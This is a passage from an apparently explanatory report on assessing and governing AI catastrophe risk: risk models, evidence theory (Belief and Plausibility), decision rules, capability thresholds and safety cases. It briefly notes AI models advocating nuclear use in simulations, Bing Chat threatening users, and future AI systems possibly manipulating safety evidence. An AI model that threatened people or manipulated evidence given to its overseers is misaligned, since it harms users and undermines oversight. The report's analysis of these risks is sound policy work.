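If a better filter stops 80%, the chance falls to 2%. An assessor can also reason from effect to cause. If an employee falls for an email, the probability that AI wrote it is 75%, which is useful because victims often can't tell. SaferAI's risk models allow less such reasoning because they contain only the probabilities needed to calculate the total.

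An assessor who wants to test a risk against a threshold needs the probability that the risk exceeds it, which can't be determined from the average alone. Suppose the threshold is an expected loss of $100 million a year. The assessor is sure that one AI system's expected loss is $90 million. For another system, there is an 80% chance that it is $50 million and a 20% chance that it is $250 million. Both average $90 million, but the first system has no chance of exceeding the threshold, while the second has a 20% chance.

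Larger networks quickly become difficult to fill in. An item with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an item with ten needs 1,024. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Neither approach solves the shortage of data. If experts can only guess how often AI-written emails succeed, putting that guess into a network won't make it more accurate.

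### Checking a risk model without a catastrophe

Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with records of past floods. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, and the purpose of the risk model is to help prevent those catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed several partial checks on such models but did not resolve this problem.

In sensitivity analysis, the assessor changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. In the ransomware baseline, the range for the number of groups spans a factor of 40, and the range for attempts spans a factor of about 7, so better information about the number of groups would narrow the estimate more. An error in an input matters less if the result hardly changes when that input varies widely. The assessor should not rely on a conclusion that plausible changes to the inputs would reverse.

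A related calculation shows how much each factor contributes to the increase from AI. SaferAI uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among its causes. When factors multiply, the method becomes simple. If AI multiplies factor $i$ by $r_i$, that factor's share of the change is

$$\frac{|\ln r_i|}{\sum_j |\ln r_j|}$$

If AI doubles the number of attempts and makes each one four times as likely to succeed, the total rises eightfold. On a logarithmic scale, the number of attempts accounts for one third of that increase and the success rate for two thirds. If the factors stay in the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers, the risk model is consistent, though it could still be wrong.

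Comparing part of a risk model with an experiment is a stronger check. A trial could measure how much AI helps novice hackers at one stage of an attack, and the assessor could compare the result with the experts' estimate. SaferAI wants to publish its predictions before such trials take place, which would prevent anyone from adjusting the estimates after seeing the results. Experts badly overestimated how many novices would complete the laboratory tasks in Active Site's trial, and similar errors in a risk model would go unnoticed without a test.

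SaferAI has also made a testable prediction. One of its risk models implies that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. If that doesn't happen, SaferAI should revise the model. A rise in attacks would be harder to interpret, because AI systems and criminal methods are both changing quickly and the rise might have another cause.

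Even if every part passed its own test, the total could be wrong because of correlations or missing scenarios. The workshop's participants therefore expected the field to need several risk models side by side. Weather forecasters already combine models in this way, giving more weight to those that have predicted best:

$$P = \sum_k w_k P_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the forecast of model $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. Weather forecasters can check their weights every day, but nobody has a record of successes and failures in forecasting AI catastrophes that could be used to set the weights, so equal weights may be the best available choice.

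Agreement between risk models about what to do can be more useful than agreement about total losses. Suppose one model estimates yearly losses at $10 million and another at $200 million, but in both, faster software repairs prevent twice as much damage as staff training. A company that can afford only one can choose the repairs without knowing which total is right. The agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same simulated experts, because they would share those experts' errors.

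The purpose also determines how good a risk model needs to be. The participants thought many current risk models work best as lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough to choose between safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe, as with the grid company's fault tree. More detail doesn't necessarily help, because every added part needs another estimate, and a very detailed result based on poor data can look more precise than it is.

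A risk model also goes out of date. The participants suggested recording the evidence behind each assumption and revising the model both on fixed dates and whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. For example, the "state of the art" systems in SaferAI's study date from 2025, and a yearly review could have left the study's figures in place through several new generations of AI systems.

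### Asking for the total directly

Because a risk model has so many uncertain parts, it might be better to skip it and ask experts to estimate the total directly, an objection SaferAI takes seriously. An expert who estimates how often a hostile state gets into a company's network can draw on everything they know about past attacks, including methods the risk model leaves out. When experts estimate many small stages, each may imagine a different attack, and the combined result may not match any attack that could really happen.

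Active Site's trial gives the objection some support, because multiplying the success rates on the separate tasks greatly underestimated how many people completed all three. But the direct forecasts for the control group were nearly twice the true rate.

SaferAI replies that an expert asked for an overall estimate has to weigh many things at once, which also leads to errors. Smaller questions are easier to answer and to connect to a benchmark. They also show where experts disagree, as Carlsmith's separate premises do. As a compromise, SaferAI divides a scenario until an expert can estimate each part, but leaves a stage whole if there are good data on its overall success rate.

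That seems right for a company deciding which safeguard to improve, because it can't work that out from a single total. SaferAI's reply is less convincing about the size of the risk, because it gives reasons to expect more accurate estimates but no comparison showing that they are more accurate. Researchers could test this by asking one group of experts to predict the overall result of a hacking trial and another group to predict the result of each stage, then running the trial. Until then, an assessor can ask experts for a direct estimate of the total risk and also calculate it from their estimates for each stage. If the direct estimate is ten times the calculated one, the risk model may be missing a scenario or treating related stages as independent, or the experts may be exaggerating. The assessor should find out which before using either number.

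## Stating what is not known

An expert who has studied a danger for years and one who is mostly guessing can both put its probability at 25%, and the number doesn't show how much evidence each has. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes that experts also report two other quantities, Belief and Plausibility, to show this. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse.

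### A half-seen die

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

You can see three of a die's six faces. One has a star and the other two are blank. The weight of evidence for rolling a star, called the Belief, is therefore 1/6. The weight of evidence against a star is 2/6, and the Plausibility is the remaining 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6 because three faces are hidden. If you looked at them, the Belief, the Plausibility and the single probability would all be the same.

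Belief and Plausibility come from evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, evidence for a claim need not imply anything about the opposite claim. Suppose Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This supports a Belief of 80% in his guilt, but it doesn't support a Belief of 20% in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her accusation is not evidence either way.

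Lohn thinks most uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes from gaps in our knowledge rather than from chance. He cites a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. That figure measures how the models behave in simulations, but experts still don't know how far leaders would defer to a model in a real crisis.

### Turning evidence into a probability

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet, $[C, N, I]$. Here $C$ is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, $N$ is the certainty that it won't, and $I$ is ignorance. The three add up to one, so

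$$\text{Belief} = C \qquad\qquad \text{Plausibility} = 1 - N = C + I$$

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To calculate a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

Very different views can produce the same probability. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], in which the last number is the expert's ignorance, both give 25%. An expert who gives the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and finds a catastrophe fairly implausible. An expert who gives the second has almost no evidence either way and can rule out very little.

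The formula assumes that the missing evidence would divide between catastrophe and safety in the same proportions as the evidence the expert already has. An analyst could just as well split the ignorance equally, which gives $p = C + I/2$.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
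| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | about 50% |
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], the die | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

Lohn suggests that experts who say "25%" might mean [0.25, 0, 0.75] if they have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. His formula would turn this into a 100% probability of catastrophe. In a footnote, he describes ignorance as a starting probability of 50%, which fits the equal split better than the formula.

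Dividing the probability an expert leaves unassigned equally among the outcomes is also unsafe, because the answer depends on how many outcomes the analyst lists. For an expert who knows almost nothing, the probability of catastrophe is about a half if the list is catastrophe and no catastrophe, but about two thirds if the list is misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, object that equal splits produce very precise statements from complete ignorance.

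The choice of conversion affects one of Lohn's suggestions. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have the same Belief, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree about the case against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. But splitting the uncertainty equally converts the same triplets to 25% and 50%, which reduces a 250-fold disagreement to a twofold one. Lohn accepts that an analyst can't work out what the groups meant without asking them.

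### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% confident that there will be a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. Before combining their estimates, an analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

The analyst multiplies each part of A's view by each part of B's. The four products are the same on either reading but count towards different things.

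| Product | If the remainder is ignorance | If the remainder is certainty of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 | Catastrophe | Conflict |
| 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17 | Catastrophe | Conflict |
| 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 | Ignorance | No catastrophe |

If the remainder is ignorance, three of the products count towards catastrophe, because an expert who doesn't know can't contradict one who has evidence. The combined triplet is [0.32, 0, 0.68], which gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

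If the remainder is certainty of safety, A and B contradict each other in two of the products, and the total conflict $K$ is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule throws the conflict away and scales up what is left:

$$C = \frac{0.03}{1 - 0.29} \approx 0.042 \qquad\qquad N = \frac{0.68}{1 - 0.29} \approx 0.958$$

Belief is therefore 3% under Yager's rule and 4.2% under Dempster's, compared with 32% when the remainder is treated as ignorance. How the analyst interprets the remainder affects Belief far more than which rule they use. But the rule greatly affects Plausibility, which is 32% under Yager's rule and 4.2% under Dempster's.

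It may seem odd that 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure. When neither expert has any ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 50%, so an expert who answers 15% counts as evidence for safety. But suppose A and B had both started at 1%, and independent discoveries had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%. Their combined odds would be

$$\frac{(0.15/0.85) \times (0.20/0.80)}{0.01/0.99} \approx 4.4$$

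which is a probability of about 81%. A triplet doesn't record where the expert started, so an analyst can't tell from the triplets alone whether 4.2% or 81% is closer to the truth.

An analyst can also discount experts who may be unreliable. If A and B leave no weight on "don't know" but the analyst considers each only 30% reliable, their triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. These conflict very little, so the two rules give similar results. Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 7.8% and a Plausibility of 58%, and Yager's gives 7.6% and 59%.

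### Experts who have read the same papers

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Suppose ten experts each have the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Either rule gives a combined Belief of

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

The calculation would be reasonable if each of the ten experts had made a separate discovery. If they had all read the same paper, it would count that paper ten times.

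Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts interpret the same evidence differently. With two experts, the analyst multiplies the matching parts of their triplets, takes the square roots and rescales the results to add up to one. For the discounted experts, $\sqrt{0.045 \times 0.06} \approx 0.052$, and the full result is [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. The pooled Belief lies between the two experts' Beliefs instead of above both, and pooling ten experts with the same triplet leaves it unchanged.

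A drawback of pooling is that any one expert can veto the rest. If expert A has strong evidence for a catastrophe and expert B has none, the pooled Belief is zero. A simple average, which Sentz and Ferson call mixing, avoids this. Members of real panels share some of their evidence but not all of it. Multiplying their views would count the shared evidence more than once, while pooling would give too little weight to the evidence each expert holds separately.

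### Zadeh's paradox

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh invented a case in which Dempster's rule gives an absurd answer. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure that it is concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. They agree only on the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule throws the conflict away:

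$$\frac{0.0001}{1 - 0.9999} = 1$$

The combined Belief in a tumour is 100%, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.01% and ignorance of 99.99%, which better reflects what is not known but is nearly useless.

The absurd answer depends on treating both doctors as infallible. Each gives the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, which leaves the tumour as the only possibility. If the analyst instead treats each doctor as 99% reliable, Belief in a tumour under Dempster's rule falls from 100% to about 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion get about 49% each. This sensitivity is worrying because nobody knows an AI expert's reliability to within one percentage point.

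Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argue that two sources should be combined only if both could be describing the same set of cases without contradicting each other. If A classifies 15 cases out of 100 as catastrophes, B classifies 20, and both call the rest safe, they must disagree about at least five cases. Lohn's two experts therefore fail this test if they are certain about every case, but pass it if they treat the remaining cases as unknown rather than safe.

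Researchers are still proposing solutions. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025), for example, would replace evidence theory with possibility theory. Sentz and Ferson consider Dempster's rule justified if the sources are reliable and any conflict is small or irrelevant, and they prefer Yager's rule as relevant conflict grows. If Yager's rule leaves mostly ignorance, they would reconsider whether to combine the evidence at all. Experts on AI catastrophe disagree so much that publishing their separate triplets would probably be more useful than publishing any combined one.

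### What Belief measures

Pearl (1990) raises a more basic objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*. He interprets Belief in a claim as the probability that the available evidence proves it, which can be very different from the probability that it is true. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know which part is probably faulty, even if they can't prove it. Similarly, a government preparing for a catastrophe wants to know how likely it is.

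In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a fair coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if the guess is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while he doesn't know what is in the sandwich. If Mary tells him what is in it, his Belief rises to 50%, whichever it is, because one side of the coin would now guarantee a win. If Paul went by Belief, he might pay Mary for this information, even though it wouldn't change his chance of winning. An assessor who went by Belief could waste money on studies in the same way.

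Pearl also denies that the gap between Plausibility and Belief measures ignorance. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, with equal chances, and the jailer tells prisoner 1 that prisoner 2 is innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. Depending on how he chooses, the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility, so the gap disappears even though nobody has learned how the jailer chooses. The gap does measure ignorance for Lohn's die, but an analyst shouldn't rely on it after combining evidence with Dempster's rule.

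Lohn quotes Pearl's concession that belief functions, the mathematical form of these Beliefs, offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In his next sentence, Pearl adds that the methods for combining evidence can't use this richness and that simpler methods challenge them. But he thinks the language matches how people talk. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" usually expects the listener to become more confident. If A and B mean their 15% and 20% in this way, the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, and the combined Belief of 32% makes more sense than 4.2%.

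### Other ways to express ignorance

People who prefer ordinary probability reply that it can express ignorance too. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curves do this by giving a probability to each possible frequency. For the die, suppose each hidden face has a one-in-three chance of having a star. The die then has a 30% chance of having one star, 44% of having two, 22% of having three and 4% of having four. The overall probability of rolling a star is still 1/3. This distribution contains more information than Belief and Plausibility, because it shows that the highest possible value, 4/6, is unlikely.

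Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) shows that ordinary joint distributions can always replace probabilities of probabilities, so using them requires no new mathematics. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) argues that the model behind a probability already contains the information about that probability's accuracy.

Choosing the distribution is difficult. Suppose two assessors have no idea how likely a catastrophe is. One treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and so is 90% sure that the true value is above 10%. The other treats every tenfold range from one in a million up to 100% as equally likely, and so is only 17% sure that the true value is above 10%. Lohn objects that distributions impose this kind of structure, which is rarely justified. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why someone who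 is unsure of a probability should be sure of the distribution over it. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) argues that any method whose degrees of belief behave like probabilities will tend to give high probability to some false hypotheses.

A distribution still seems the better choice if an assessor has data to determine its shape, such as results from several trials. Without such data, an assessor can give a probability range, which doesn't require a shape. For the die, the range runs from 1/6 to 4/6, which are also the values of Belief and Plausibility. Ranges are also more flexible than belief functions. Pearl shows that no belief function can express the knowledge that each of three possible outcomes has a probability of at most one half, but three ranges can.

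However, ranges are hard to update. A range of 0% to 100% stays the same after evidence that doubles the odds, because doubling odds of zero still gives zero and certainty can't increase. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2021) found that two of the updating rules they studied can't be used to learn from data without prior information. One rule can also narrow a range while another widens it.

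Distributions, ranges and triplets all require a list of outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that nobody can fully list the harms that advanced AI might cause, and suggests systematically constructing hypothetical scenarios of harm. The scenarios don't show how likely each harm is, but they can reveal a danger that nobody had thought to ask the experts about. An assessor could use them to decide which questions to ask, and then collect triplets for each question.

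### Two extra questions

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities and to add two questions. One is how sure they are that the harm will happen, or how much evidence points to it. The other is how sure they are that it won't, or how much evidence points against it.

The answers supply $C$ and $N$ directly, and the remainder is ignorance. Policymakers would not need a conversion formula or a combination rule, so they could avoid most of the problems above. The questions would also be easy to add to a survey such as LEAP's. But readers would have to interpret Plausibility carefully, because a high figure can reflect either a lack of research or a serious threat. If nobody has investigated a danger, its triplet is [0, 0, 1] and its Plausibility is 100%. The triplet also doesn't determine what a government should do about a wide gap.

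Lohn says the answers might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, because it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. He hopes there will never be enough AI catastrophes to find out which is more accurate, and says the main aim is to understand and communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

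Researchers could still test Lohn's two questions on events other than catastrophes, such as next year's AI benchmark scores. They could ask forecasters for both probabilities and triplets, then check whether the probabilities were least accurate where the forecasters had reported the most ignorance. When Lohn wrote the brief, he had not seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk, and no test has shown that experts' answers to his questions would be more accurate than the probabilities they already give.

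## Deciding before the evidence is complete

An assessor might report that a catastrophe has a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 60%. A government still has to decide whether to pay for a safeguard. It needs a decision rule to do that, and different rules require different evidence.

### One safeguard, several rules

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss. If the chance without it is $p$ a year, a government that wants to minimise expected loss should buy the safeguard when

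$$0.5 \times p \times \$1{,}000\text{ billion} > \$2\text{ billion}$$

which means when $p$ is above 0.4%. The assessor only has to say which side of 0.4% the chance is on. Two experts who put it at 1% and 20% disagree enormously about AI, but they should agree about this safeguard.

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) recommends that AI policy follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because it doesn't require anyone to quantify the risk. But a government that applied maximin literally would reject this safeguard, because the worst outcome without it is a loss of $1 trillion, and the worst outcome with it is the same loss plus the $2 billion spent on the safeguard. If the safeguard were certain to prevent the loss, the government would have to buy it at any price below $1 trillion, even if the chance of the loss were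 one in a billion.

Tokson avoids the second problem by requiring a "nontrivial" risk, which makes the rule depend on probability again. A more workable version applies maximin to a range of probabilities. If the assessor's range is 0.1% to 1%, the government plans for 1%. Its expected cost is then $7 billion a year with the safeguard and $10 billion without, so it buys the safeguard. This rule suits an assessor who can give only a range. However, the range for a danger nobody has studied goes up to 100%, so the government could spend the most on the dangers it knows least about.

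A third approach is to fix a risk threshold in advance. Suppose the law allows at most a 0.3% chance of the loss each year, and the assessor thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The safeguard halves the risk, so the average falls from 0.55% to 0.275%, which is below the limit. But if the true chance is 1%, the safeguard lowers it only to 0.5%, which is above the limit. The law therefore also has to specify how sure the assessor must be that the risk is within the limit.

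### What better evidence is worth

With the same two possibilities, the safeguard prevents an average of $2.75 billion in losses a year, for a net gain of $0.75 billion. Knowing which chance is correct would be better still.

| True yearly chance | Average loss prevented | Net gain from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | –$1.5 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | $3 billion |

A government that knew the answer would buy the safeguard only in the second case and would gain $1.5 billion a year on average. The knowledge is therefore worth $0.75 billion a year, nearly 400 times the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial.

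Real studies are less conclusive. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth $0.3 billion a year, but one that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. Even after a reassuring result from the weaker study, the average chance would be 0.46%, high enough that the government would still buy the safeguard.

Suppose a perfect study takes one year. The government can buy the safeguard now or wait for the result.

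| Plan | Average gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Buy now, then keep or drop the safeguard after the study | $14.25 billion |
| Wait for the study, then decide | $13.5 billion |
| Buy now, with no way to drop the safeguard later | $7.5 billion |

Acting early is the best option if the government can later reverse its decision, and the worst if it can't. The evidence dilemma's concern about entrenching bad measures is therefore a good reason to make early measures easy to withdraw. These calculations assume that society recovers from the loss, but no later gain could make up for extinction during a year of waiting.

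### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly promise to act when a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model before releasing it, and to do so during development as well for a Critical model.

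In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the higher level, Critical, to Astra, an unreleased model. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says only that the company could not rule out that Astra could do this. On that basis, OpenAI halted work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

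OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold because of Astra and the Hugging Face incident. Monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%. A forum analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had noted that the framework did not yet specify responses to Critical thresholds, so OpenAI probably had to work out some of these steps as it went.

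Anthropic (2026) has found it hard to tell when a model crosses one of its pre-set thresholds, which it calls "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, and slower laboratory trials haven't settled the question. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but it acknowledges that its uncertainty makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

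Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private August figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. In November, Anthropic decided it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

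It makes sense for a threshold to take forecasts into account, because faster progress shows up in benchmarks only after the research that caused it. But Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts, so the public can't check the decision. A threshold that depends on observed results is easier to check, but the company may cross it before anyone notices.

Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan explains it, each company would promise not to cross a limit based on pretraining loss and other measures until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A limit based on pretraining loss alone would not have distinguished o3 from GPT-4o, although o3 was much more capable.

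Companies can also rewrite their own thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what competitors do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development. In the example, if one company caused a quarter of the risk and spent the $2 billion to halve only that share, the break-even chance would rise from 0.4% to 1.6%.

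Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the change broke promises people had relied on. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A threshold fixed in advance is most useful when it becomes hard to keep, but that is also when a company has the strongest reason to revise a voluntary one.

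### Thresholds stated as risk

Older industries set limits on the harm itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety engineers usually require operators to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

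No comparable limit is in general use for AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI 20% on how well it defines the risk it will tolerate. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

A limit on risk would take into account factors that capability thresholds often omit, such as who the attackers are. But nobody could reliably show that a model met the limit, because an assessor who can't tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk can't show that a risk is as low as one in 10,000.

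Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Regulators could also use a risk model to choose the capability level at which a company must act. The company could then test for that level, and the risk model would show how that level relates to harm.

Either kind of threshold needs a safety margin, because tests can miss skills and attackers can get around safeguards. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should include one, but Ziosi and colleagues find that they often leave it out. Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer until 2024, when the company dropped that figure because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

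### Safety cases

To build a safety case, a developer divides the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For example, the claim that a model won't help terrorists make a virus might depend on showing that its filters block dangerous requests and that nobody can steal the model and remove the filters. For future models, Anthropic now recommends a "strong argument" of this kind instead of a fixed list of safeguards.

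The easiest safety case is that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that companies are running out of tests that can show this. Without such tests, a developer has to base its safety case on the model's safeguards and behaviour. By that point, according to Anthropic's policy, AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

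A safety case can also be wrong. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% a year, and reviewers are 95% sure that the argument is sound. If it isn't, they think the chance is 1%. The overall chance is then

$$0.95 \times 0.01\% + 0.05 \times 1\% \approx 0.06\%$$

Most of this total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Even if the argument put the chance at zero, the total would fall only to 0.05% unless the reviewers were more confident in the argument. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that they may create a false sense of safety where the risks are numerous or poorly understood. Safety cases are still useful because they let critics see which claims to challenge.

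### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI leads governments to neglect some risks, because the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and by the 5% standard used earlier, nine safe flights rule out only failure rates above 28%.

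Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". This history shows that industries can use such demands to cause delay, but not that the people making them about AI are wrong. Casper and colleagues warn against treating these people as a single camp.

The most useful distinction Casper and colleagues draw is between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to list nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, for which they list 15 goals.

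| Type | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Government institutes that study risks and evaluate systems |
| Records from developers | Registration of frontier models, including unreleased ones; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; use of computing power; shutdown procedures |
| Scrutiny of the records | Access for authorities and, with redactions, the public; power for courts to compare a developer's records with those of its peers |
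| Other evidence | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

The strongest reason to make the records compulsory is that companies can benefit from not keeping them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A voluntary system therefore rewards companies that avoid finding out about dangers.

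They answer two objections. Some developers might find the rules burdensome, but the largest have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. Others might fear that the records will lead to stricter laws, but this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers.

These are good answers for cheap measures such as registration. Independent assessments cost more, and the worked example shows that a study has no value for a decision that none of its possible results would change. A government that asks for a record should therefore say which findings would lead it to act. Process rules also leave most of the danger in place while the evidence accumulates.

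### The case for a higher bar

The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, thinks new AI rules should wait until we understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. A group of 17 researchers takes the milder position that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor object to costly restrictions based on speculative probabilities.

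Mistaken precaution has costs. If the $2 billion safeguard also delayed $3 billion a year in benefits, such as new medicines, the break-even chance would rise from 0.4% to 1%. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development but not pausing it, partly because a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

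Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He and Amodei are each guarding against a disaster, so maximin can't settle their disagreement without a judgement about which disaster is worse. Most people would also want to know which is more likely.

Requiring proof of marginal risk is reasonable if someone can supply the proof, but Active Site's trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in novices' odds of success. If AI had doubled the odds, a government that waited for a significant result from such a trial would fail to act 64% of the time. There is also no agreed baseline for measuring marginal risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous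 model or a competitor's.

Resilience, which means limiting the damage from a disaster whatever its cause, avoids part of this problem. Faster vaccine production is one example. Suppose a $2 billion programme halves the damage from any $1 trillion disaster, and causes other than AI already create a 0.3% chance of such a disaster each year. AI then needs to add only 0.1 percentage points for the programme to break even. This makes resilience a good early choice when people disagree about AI, though it offers little protection against extinction or against an AI system that works to prevent recovery.

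*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It treats modelling, simulation and historical experience as evidence, so a government can act before harm occurs but must still give reasons that others can examine.

### Who has to prove what

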